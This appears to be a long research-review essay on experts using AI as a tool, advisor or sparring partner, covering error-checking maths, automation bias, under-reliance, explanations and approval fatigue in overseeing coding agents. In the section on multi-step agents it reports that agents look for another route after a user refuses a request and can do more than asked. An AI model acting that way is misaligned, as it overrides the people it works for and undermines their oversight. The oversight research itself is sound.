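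Checking also accounts for much of the gap between advertised and actual time savings. OpenAI announced that leading models could complete the professional tasks in its GDPval benchmark about 100 times faster than experts. *GDPval* (2025) puts the speed-up for GPT-5, now an old model, at 1.12 to 1.39 times once an expert reviews each output and redoes the failures. This comparison somewhat understates the AI's advantage because it leaves out the time professionals spend reviewing human work.

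### How much to check

A time sheet can make skipped checks look like efficiency. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who ask the same model for a one-page brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One compares the draft with the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes, leaving both errors for someone else to find.

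Lijo then works out how much checking is worthwhile. Let κ be the average time it takes to find an error that is there, R the time to repair it, and c the time it costs later if nobody catches it. Checking pays only if the share of drafts with an error is above

q† = κ / (c − R)

If finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 and cleaning up after a missed one takes 600, the threshold is 0.85%. When the model's error rate is above the threshold, a person who knows the true rate checks each draft until the chance of a remaining error falls to 0.85%, whether the model errs in 2% of drafts or 20%. A better model therefore saves her time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until it is good enough to use unchecked.

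With the same numbers, someone who trusts the model too much, believing errors are ten times rarer than they are, spends about 12 fewer minutes on each task but loses about 33 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. She also needs a lot of evidence before she can safely stop checking. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%, she would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. Twenty clean drafts in a row are still compatible with an error rate of almost 14%.

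These results depend on a simple model of how people search for errors, which Lijo tested only on an AI reviewer. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafting model's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate.

### Why organisations accept tools

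Organisations like the tool role for reasons that have little to do with time. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais (2026), in *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies, 15 of them twice. The interviewers didn't introduce the words "tool" and "teammate", but the distinction, which had five parts, kept coming up.

| | Tool framing | Teammate framing |
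|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A human; the model supplies suggestions or drafts | Shared or unclear; the model contributes to reasoning or judgements |
| Who is accountable | Clearly a human, who can justify the outcome | Spread out or disputed |
| Oversight | Explicit reviews, checkpoints and limits | Hard to formalise or enforce |
| How people see errors | As a limitation or misuse of the tool | Unclear who is responsible |
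| Acceptance | Often acceptable under existing rules | Often contested or delayed |

A company that adopts AI as a tool can keep its existing reviews and named owners, so someone is already responsible if a draft is wrong. If it treats AI as a teammate, it must also settle who owns a judgement that the model helped to form, and the interviewees' employers often had no answer. Some teams narrowed a system's tasks or added reviews until it counted as a tool, and others gave up on systems that they thought would improve performance. One engineer said, "The breakthrough wasn't making the model better. It was making the role clearer." Interviewees welcomed an AI teammate for brainstorming, as long as the final judgement clearly belonged to a person.

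Interviews like these show how people justify a role, but not whether their control is real. Vishwarupe and colleagues didn't measure how often reviewers changed or rejected anything. The tool framing can also cover systems that act as advisors. One software engineer was comfortable as long as the model was "suggesting things and I'm still deciding", but if it suggests an answer to the question he has to decide, it is an advisor. A company could approve a system as a tool because of the reviews around it, and then use it for advice.

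### Control through drafts, summaries and shortlists

Park's argument about real authority also applies to preparatory work, even when the AI recommends nothing. He lists sorting incoming cases, generating options and condensing long documents among the reasons organisations adopt AI, and all three help determine what the decision-maker considers. He draws on economic models in which someone who controls information can steer a decision by choosing what to reveal.

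The replacement clause shows how this could happen. The lawyer asks for a £2 million cap on liability, but the draft applies the cap to each claim. Three large claims could then cost the company £6 million, when it is insured for only £2 million. She may well catch this, because the words are on the page. She is less likely to notice that the draft doesn't exclude the utility's lost revenue, or that the AI's summary of the contract omits a duty to report faults within 24 hours. If neither point comes up, she accepts these terms without having decided to.

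A lawyer who knows the contract only from an AI's summary is informed, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, only about the summary. However carefully she weighs it, its omissions will still shape her advice. This argument is theoretical. Park's experiments tested which recommendations models would give, not what their summaries omitted, so they can't show how much authority shifts to the AI this way.

Omissions are easier to measure when the AI selects from a fixed collection. Williams notes that lawyers can calculate what share of the relevant documents a document-review system found, because they know which documents it searched. Suppose such a system rejects 4,900 of 5,000 emails. If a lawyer reads a random sample of 60 rejected emails and finds none relevant, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the rejected emails are relevant. That could still be about 240 emails, so she may want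 a larger sample. She can't check a draft clause for omissions this way, because there is no list of everything the AI might have put in it.

### Access to a chatbot without a defined task

A tool's output can also have too little effect. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 trial that randomly assigned 50 US doctors to work with or without GPT-4, then a leading model. Both groups could use their normal reference sources and had an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

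The trial is now mainly of historical interest, but people still wrongly cite it as proof that AI doesn't help doctors. The plausible range for the difference ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The 92% figure also needs careful interpretation, because clinicians had already selected and summarised the information in each case. In a related trial with 92 doctors, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, those with GPT-4 scored higher on questions about managing a patient's care.

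Goh and colleagues gave doctors access to a chatbot without defining a task for it, but refined the prompt for the model working alone. The gap could therefore be due to poor prompting or to doctors dismissing correct suggestions they had seen. Better instructions would help with prompting, but might not fix the dismissal of correct suggestions, which is a form of under-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested neither explanation. A later trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, built on Goh and colleagues' result and changed the workflow.

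### When the tool takes many steps

Many AI tools are now agents, which carry out a series of actions such as searching the web, running code and editing files. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles that the user of an agent can have.

| User's role | What the agent does | How the user can control it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request | Plans and directs the work |
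| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the plan, divides the tasks, takes over at any time |
| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | Gives feedback, pauses the agent, requests changes |
| Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or reaches a consequential action | Supplies what is missing, approves or refuses |
| Observer | Makes all the decisions | Reads the logs, uses an emergency off-switch |

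Feng and colleagues apply all five roles to one request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator chooses which reports to read and which data to analyse, while the agent suggests search terms and writes summaries. For an approver, the agent chooses the literature, the research questions and most of the data, then asks the approver to provide a password or confirm the report's format. The approver has the right to refuse but has done almost none of the thinking. The operator clearly uses the agent as a tool, and so does a collaborator who frames the question and chooses the evidence herself. From the consultant role onwards, the agent does much of the work that made the expert's judgement independent.

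Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so the same agent can work at any of these levels. An organisation can restrict even a very capable agent to following an operator's instructions. If the organisation chooses the approver role instead, its control depends on how carefully people approve the agent's actions, and the best evidence on that comes from programming.

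In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. They distinguish reviewing an agent's code from approving its actions, since a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and only 20% of the whole sample logged or audited what agents did. The results are self-reported, though people seldom exaggerate their carelessness in surveys, and the sample wasn't representative.

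Supervision was also tiring. Most of the developers (83%) said agents reduced their workload, yet 63% found at least half of the ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Understanding code they hadn't written was the most demanding activity.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a more direct measure. In an experiment Anthropic commissioned, a research company put one clearly dangerous command among the approval requests shown to 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to support replacing most approval requests with an automated check. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, so developers at work may do better. Still, the decline matches reports from software practitioners in *Let the Agent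 Do It?* (2026), who said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped review when they were in a hurry.

Reviewers may also scrutinize AI work less closely as months pass. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and their comments on specific lines fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything. However, the study didn't measure the quality of the agents' code, and if it improved, approving more of it with fewer comments was partly reasonable.

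Approving less often doesn't always mean paying less attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent run for longer without approving each step, but interrupt it more often. Anthropic also found that users approved 97% of requests for a single action but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Most single actions are probably harmless, so the 97% proves little by itself. But a plan lets an expert judge things that a single command often doesn't, such as whether the agent has understood the problem.

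It therefore makes sense for the agent to ask for approval of its plan and of any action that is hard to undo, and to ask less often in between. Similarly, 65% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to do so when instructions were ambiguous. The lawyer could approve a search plan, let the agent read decisions without interruption, and give it no means of emailing the utility. The last restriction matters because refusing a request may not stop an agent. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal, and they can do more than the user asked without exceeding their permissions.

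An organisation can also watch for signs that approval has become a habit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether review time fails to rise as the work gets more complex, or falls while the approval rate stays the same. It also suggests rotating reviewers between tasks and splitting long oversight jobs into shifts. To measure review time, an organisation needs to record how long the reviewer had the work open, because the time between submission and review can be misleading. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while reviewers wrote fewer comments, probably because the code spent longer waiting in a queue.

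## Giving AI the role of an advisor

An AI used as an advisor answers the question the expert has to decide, such as whether the pump-software client should sign. The lawyer can accept the recommendation, reject it or adjust it, for example by insisting on a lower cap than the AI proposed. She could forward the advisor's answer to the client unchanged, whereas a tool's output still leaves her with a decision to make.

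### Measuring how far advice moves a judgement

Psychologists study advice with an arrangement called the judge-advisor system. A person, the "judge", makes an estimate, sees an advisor's estimate and then gives a final one. The usual measure of the advisor's influence is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the lawyer thinks a serious claim over the pump software would cost £3 million. The AI estimates £5 million, and she settles on £3.8 million. She has moved £0.8 million of the £2 million between her first estimate and the AI's, so the weight of advice is 0.4. It would be 0 if she had ignored the AI and 1 if she had adopted its figure. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, describe the final judgement as a weighted average of the decision-maker's prior belief and the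 advice.

The right weight for the advisor's estimate depends on how accurate the human and the advisor are. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight is h² / (h² + a²), where h is the typical size of the human's error and a is the typical size of the advisor's. If the two are equally accurate, each estimate should get a weight of 0.5. If the AI's errors are half the size of the lawyer's, its estimate should get 0.8.

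People usually give advice less weight than this. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved their judgments 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor was described as low in quality, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when the advisor was described as high in quality. *Context of advice* describes it as a robust finding that people give too little weight to advisors who are at least as good as themselves, and calls this egocentric discounting.

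These averages can hide very different behaviour. Ten lawyers have an average weight of 0.4 if each moves 40% of the way to the AI's figure, but also if four adopt it and six ignore it. The measure also requires a first estimate, so it can't be used when an expert starts by asking the AI. And it doesn't show whether moving was a good idea, since an expert who adopts the AI's figure has a weight of 1 whether that figure is right or wrong.

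### Following wrong advice

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 457 clinicians in 13 US states on written cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Predictions from a standard AI model, shown with explanations, raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with working unaided. Systematically biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. Because the same clinicians did better unaided, the fall means that bad advice led them to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided, an effect known as automation bias.

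Biased advice lowered accuracy by more than twice as much as standard advice raised it. If both effects held in a hospital that received a mixture of the two, advice would lower accuracy overall once more than about 28% of the predictions were biased.

Training doesn't remove the problem. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2026), Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored an average of 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose recommendations had no errors. About 70% of participants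 in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day, and her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the nerves and muscles. The AI recommended a diagnosis of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which is fatal, citing the result of an electrical muscle test that did not appear in the case.

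The averages cover all six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the doctors with flawed advice scored about 23 points lower on the other three. The trial had no group working without AI, so some of that gap may come from missing the good advice the other group received rather than from being misled. All the doctors had also taken the course, so the trial can't show whether doctors without training would have done worse.

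Experience partly protects experts from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. AI advisors commonly start with a run of correct answers in practice too, because organisations usually test a system before adopting it.

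All three experiments made errors far more common than a hospital would knowingly tolerate. A trial in ordinary care found no sign that doctors were copying a chatbot. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot with notes from consultations without it. A classifier could barely tell them apart, and there were no significant differences in diagnosis, test orders or treatment plans. This suggests that doctors weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen when the chatbot was wrong, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly agreed with what the doctors were going to write anyway.

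### Discounting right advice

The best-known experiment on under-reliance also comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of disease. The AI, a 2019 model called CheXpert, is now outdated, but the experiment is still the most detailed account of how experts combine a machine's answer with their own.

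In the August 2026 version of their analysis, Agarwal and colleagues report on 227 radiologists, measuring accuracy by agreement with a panel of five chest specialists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The advice improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out.

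To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. Their model uses odds, so a probability of 50% is odds of 1 and a probability of 90% is odds of 9:

log(final odds) = b · log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d · log(own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output is if the patient has the disease than if not. A radiologist who combined everything correctly would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and their own view (d). The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave their own view nearly full weight and the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

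The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, but that alone can't explain why advice made some readings worse. A radiologist who only under-reacts still adjusts their assessment in the right direction, which is better than not adjusting it at all. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had just examined.

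A radiologist might see a cloudy patch and put the probability of pneumonia at 50%. The AI then gives an output that is nine times as likely with pneumonia as without. If the AI has picked up something she missed, she should go up to 90%. If she gives its output a weight of 0.26, she goes only to 64%, which is too low. If the AI has detected the same patch, she has learned nothing new and should stay at 50%. With the same weight she still goes to 64%, which is too high, because she counts the patch twice.

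*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a general theory. In their model, the benefit of advice is the value of what the AI adds to the expert's knowledge, minus the loss from the expert's mistakes in using it. The outcome depends on overlap, the share of the AI's information that the expert already has. With little overlap, advice helps even an expert who counts the shared information twice. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes decisions worse and only a strong one improves them. With high overlap, giving the expert advice is never the best arrangement. Overlap stays roughly constant as the AI improves, as long as it draws on the same sources.

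The theory has a practical use, although Amin and colleagues have not tested it on experts. An AI that reads the same contract and the same policy as the lawyer has mostly the same information as she does, so its agreement should make her only slightly more confident. An AI that has compared the clause with thousands of settled disputes can add more. An organisation choosing an advisor should therefore ask what information the system has that its experts lack, as well as how often it is right.

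Under-reliance also isn't universal. In the radiology experiment, 48% of participants improved with advice. According to later studies cited by Agarwal and colleagues, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicts who will benefit, but radiologists who judge their own accuracy more realistically gain more. Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025) reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-authored the experiment, has since described radiology as "stuck between distrust and dependence".

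### Why explanations don't reliably help

Explanations of the AI's answer could address both failures by helping the expert follow good advice and catch bad advice, but they did little to reduce the harm from biased predictions in a study by Jabbour and colleagues. The Hospitalist, a US medical magazine, reports that 226 clinicians in the study saw explanations and 231 did not. The explanations highlighted the areas of the chest X-ray that the model had used. The limited benefit makes sense, because highlighting those areas does not show whether the model's conclusion was right.

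Explanations add little to good AI advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, rose to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and reached 88.5% when they also saw an image showing what had influenced the prediction. The last gain could be due to chance.

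Explanations can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing shape to work out. Participants got 37% right alone and 50% after seeing the AI's answer. When they then saw an explanation, their accuracy barely changed (49%), but they became more confident.

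Cohen and colleagues got a different result with logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. They chose the questions so that the AI answered 60% correctly, and randomly assigned 80 people to four kinds of advice.

| What participants saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the correct answer when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
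| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here the AI's explanation helped people both accept right answers and catch wrong ones, although they still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. The result probably differs from the puzzles because a reader can compare each step of a verbal argument with the wording of the question, while a written account of how shapes relate is much harder to check. The participants weren't lawyers and each group had only 20 people, so the exact percentages matter less than the contrast with the puzzles.

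Most of the evidence about remedies comes from novices. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of them with novices, that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Interventions such as explanations improved this in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Experts have more knowledge with which to test an explanation, but that knowledge was not enough for the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment.

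An explanation is therefore most useful when it contains claims that the expert can check against another source. In the myasthenia case, a doctor who looked for the muscle test in the file would have found that it wasn't there. Similarly, the lawyer can compare a quoted exclusion with the policy itself, but an assurance that the risk is "consistent with market practice" gives her nothing to look up.

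### Showing how confident the AI is

Another remedy is to tell the expert how far to trust each answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 AI-trained doctors and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. As in the earlier trial, three of six recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

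This is one of the more promising results for the advisor role, but the rating was an average from three language models of different families, not ChatGPT's own confidence, so the doctors were in effect getting a second opinion on the advice. Other models may easily detect an error that a researcher has planted. They are less likely to detect a natural error if they learned the same mistake from similar training data, and the light might then be green on a wrong answer. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so it can't show which helped.

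Probabilities alone have helped less. In the LSAT experiment, people who saw the AI's probabilities did no better than those who saw only its answer. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment also received probabilities, after an introduction to the AI's performance and 50 worked examples. When the AI's probability for a disease was between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. They seem to have taken an uncertain answer as a sign of disease.

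A display is easier to use if it shows the expert what to do differently. A red light can mean "read the file again before you accept this". With a figure of 40%, she has to work out how much of it she already knew. An organisation should also check the display against its own past cases, because a badly calibrated light would draw attention away from the errors.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

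Experts can also agree with a recommendation but disagree with the reasons for it. Suppose the AI advises the pump company not to sign because courts never enforce unlimited indemnities. The advice may be sound, but the reason is false, and a lawyer who checks only the conclusion could pass that reason on to the client. The client might then sign a similar contract next year, believing that no court would enforce the clause.

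*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) is a study of personal values that varied AI advisors' recommendations separately from their reasons. In the study, 121 members of the public considered eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. Each participant saw replies from three AI advisors. One recommended the option that fitted the participant's values, for reasons that also fitted them. Another recommended the same option for reasons the participant cared less about. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option.

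Participants chose the third advisor most often, in 40% of cases. They chose the one that matched them completely in 31% and the one that matched only their decision in 29%. Many people apparently like to hear a different conclusion from someone who cares about the same things. The preference disappeared when participants imagined using the advisors for new tasks. Participants were also warier when the AI had more control. They declined all three advisors in 12% of choices about consulting an AI, 27% of choices about letting it draft a message and 38% of choices about letting it act for them.

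The study doesn't show that such advice leads to better decisions. The dilemmas had no correct answers, and Park and colleagues measured which advisor people chose, not whether they changed their minds. For professional work, the study's main lesson is that agreeing with an advisor's conclusion is a poor way to judge the advisor. An organisation that reviews an AI's past recommendations should examine the reasons for them, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

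### Passing the advice on

Experts often present AI advice to people who know less than they do, and how they present it affects whom those people listen to. In *Knowing Enough to Be Dangerous*, Leonardi and Leavell (2026) compared two urban planning organisations in the western United States, which they call Ocean and Mountain. Both used UrbanSim, an AI-powered simulation that predicts how policies will affect housing, land prices and traffic 20 years ahead. They drew on 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation.

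Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) contrasts how the two groups of planners presented the output. Ocean's planners stressed that the data were detailed and the computation sophisticated. They used 3D graphics and spoke of what "will happen". Mountain's planners used ordinary charts, left out much of the detail and treated the simulation as one aid to their own judgement. They also kept discussions about what residents wanted separate from the modelling.

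At Ocean, members of the public became absorbed in the simulated future and no longer saw why they needed planners to interpret it, which increasingly marginalised the planners. At Mountain, people still treated the predictions as abstract and relied on the planners to turn their aims into concrete plans. UrbanSim had no formal authority in either place, but Ocean's planners gave away their real authority by presenting its output as certain.

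The study covered only two organisations, so other differences between them could explain part of this. It also measured the planners' standing, not the quality of their plans. Mountain's approach protected the experts partly by limiting what the public could see and do, and a resident might reasonably object to that. But nobody can forecast the use of each plot of land 20 years ahead, so Mountain's restraint also gave people a more accurate picture of how uncertain the predictions were.

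If a lawyer forwards an AI report that puts the chance of a claim above £2 million at 3.2%, her client may conclude that the matter is settled and that the lawyer's opinion adds little. She could instead explain that large claims are uncommon, that nobody has enough data for a precise figure, and that the exclusions in the policy matter more. The client would then know that the estimate of risk is a guess and that the advice about exclusions is based on a policy the lawyer has read.

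### What a veto is worth

An expert with an AI advisor always keeps a veto, but using it can make decisions worse. On the LSAT questions, participants who saw the AI's explanation followed 89.2% of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. They scored 72.5%, compared with the AI's 60%. With an advisor that was right 90% of the time, the same rates would have given them only 85%, because they would have rejected more right answers than they corrected wrong ones. At those rates, the veto stops helping once the advisor is right about 81% of the time. People might well defer more to a better advisor, but they would then also catch fewer of its errors.

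A veto improves results much more when the expert knows something the AI doesn't. Suppose an AI gives the right advice on 90 contracts out of 100, and six of its ten errors occur because it never sees the exclusions in the client's insurance policy. A lawyer who reads the exclusions, and overrules the AI only when they contradict it, raises the total to 96, even if she is no better than the AI at contract law. Similarly, the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment were more accurate when they had the patient's clinical history, which the AI never saw.

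Experts also have to use what they know. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied three departments in which professionals had access to opaque AI systems. Professionals in only one department consistently took the AI's results into account in their final judgements, and they had developed ways of questioning the results and relating them to their own knowledge. Professionals in the other two departments did not use the results in their final decisions, so the AI did not serve as an advisor in practice.

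Anyone assigning this role should therefore specify what the expert will examine besides the recommendation, and give her time to do it. For the indemnity, the lawyer could read the clause and the policy exclusions herself and ask the client what would happen if a pump failed. If she has only the AI's recommendation and its reasons, she has little chance of catching a wrong answer that sounds plausible.

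## Giving AI the role of a sparring partner

A lawyer who uses AI as a sparring partner has to form her own position first, so that the AI has something to argue against. Before she asks it for objections to her memo on a pump-software contract, she has read the indemnity clause and decided what she would advise.

### What "sparring" means

Researchers often call AI a sparring partner but seldom say what they mean. Herrmann searched for papers from 2015 to 2024 that mentioned artificial intelligence, a sparring partner and learning, and got 650 results. After he set aside the rarely cited and irrelevant ones, only 16 discussed sparring with AI in any depth. He found no clear definition in them and very little about learning at work.

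In a paper for a 2025 conference, he therefore proposed his own definition of sparring as cooperation mixed with challenge, at the user's level of skill. Such sparring helps people consider more ideas, or think critically about an idea, their own skills or the AI. They can come away feeling that they are improving or are already better than the AI.

Herrmann distinguishes explicit and implicit sparring. In the explicit mode, someone designs or prompts the AI to spar, for example by criticising a draft or playing a difficult customer. In the implicit mode, the AI has no such instructions. A user might ask it to solve a problem and then try to beat its solution, much as a chess player improves by playing against a program that isn't set up to teach.

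Herrmann's main concern is training people. He suggests that sparring can end once the user can predict what the AI will produce or answer all its questions. A lawyer working on a contract, however, wants to know whether a particular memo is right. An objection far above her level might discourage her in training, but it could be the most useful one she gets before a client signs, and an AI that adapted to her level might leave it out. The implicit mode also suits training better than decisions, because an AI that answers first is acting as an advisor.

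### Programs that criticised an expert's plan

The idea of testing an expert's decision this way is much older than language models. In *Medical Plan-Analysis*, Perry Miller (1983) described ATTENDING, a program that critiqued a doctor's plan for anaesthetising a patient. It identified the plan's risks and discussed the trade-offs between them. Trainee anaesthetists used it experimentally. An article about the program, titled *ATTENDING*, contrasts it with medical systems that in effect try to tell doctors what to do. It argues that doctors may accept critiques more readily, and that critiques may avoid some legal and social problems.

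A critique also suits decisions with several acceptable answers. For example, an AI advisor has to choose one anaesthetic plan, and a doctor who prefers another may dismiss it. An AI critic only has to check the doctor's own plan for serious dangers.

A program that critiques an expert's plan can also produce plans of its own. *Critiquing* describes TraumAID, a program for the first phase of treating severe injuries. Its developers first built it to produce treatment plans, then had to work out how to communicate them so that doctors would act on them. They decided to have the doctor enter what she intended to do and the program respond with a critique. The critique was therefore a way both to influence the doctor and to leave the decision with her.

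Gerhard Fischer built software critics for designers and programmers, including one in 1987 for LISP code. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) says his critics pointed out where a designer's reasoning broke down, to prompt a deeper understanding of the problem.

Rule-based critics could raise only the kinds of objection that someone had programmed into them. A language model can criticise a memo on almost any subject without that preparation, but it can also make up an objection that no expert would have written.

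### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposed a related approach, called evaluative AI, in response to systems that recommend an answer and then explain why it is correct. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls what those systems do "recommend and defend". With evaluative AI, the expert chooses a hypothesis and asks for the evidence for and against it. The system may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it doesn't have to recommend any of them.

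Unlike a sparring partner that only attacks, such a system can also show that the expert's position is strong. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) built one using a measure called the weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log(probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true / probability if it is false)

Suppose a doctor suspects pneumonia. If fever is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it, fever has a weight of log 3, or +1.1. If a clear chest X-ray is a fifth as common in patients with pneumonia, its weight is log 0.2, or −1.6. The system shows her both weights and leaves the judgement to her. If the findings are independent, she can add the weights to get −0.5, which counts slightly against pneumonia. By adding them, she recovers much of the recommendation that the system did not give.

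In two experiments, people who used this approach made more accurate decisions than people who received a recommendation with an explanation. They also followed wrong answers less often, although under-reliance rose slightly. They concentrated more on the evidence presented than on their own background knowledge. This could be a drawback for experts, whose knowledge the system may lack.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no improvement in decisions, and its participants engaged only superficially with the arguments for and against. Withholding the AI's recommendation evidently doesn't guarantee that people will weigh the evidence themselves, so a sparring procedure should require them to respond to that evidence.

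### A procedure for testing a decision

An expert can spar with an ordinary chatbot in five steps.

1. She writes down her position, her reasons and what would change her mind, before the AI sees the case.
2. She asks for the strongest objections, up to a fixed number, with evidence that she can look up for each. She tells the AI that it may answer that it has no serious objection.
3. She checks the evidence and writes an answer to every objection.
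4. She keeps, revises or drops her position.
5. She records what changed and why.

The wording of the request matters. Herrmann's sample prompts include "convince me that I am wrong" and a question about whether the user's solution covers all the relevant aspects. The first calls for an argument, but a model that tends to agree could answer the second with a reassuring yes.

Lawyers can also use a ready-made version of the second step. Legal Futures' *Solicitor builds AI adversary designed to dismantle legal arguments* describes Opposing Counsel, a free set of instructions that the London solicitor Larissa Meredith-Flister wrote for AI assistants. A lawyer supplies a draft and answers questions about the case. The AI then identifies the strongest line of attack, tests the logic, points out gaps in the evidence and describes how a sceptical judge would react.

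Meredith-Flister gives the example of a submission that accuses a company of abusing a dominant position because it has a 60% market share and exclusive agreements with retailers. The AI would object that the submission never defines the market, and that a broader definition would make the company look less dominant. It would also object that the submission doesn't show that rivals lacked other ways to reach consumers. These objections are useful because they show the lawyer what is missing. But the example comes from the tool's designer, and Legal Futures reports no test of how often the tool's objections are sound.

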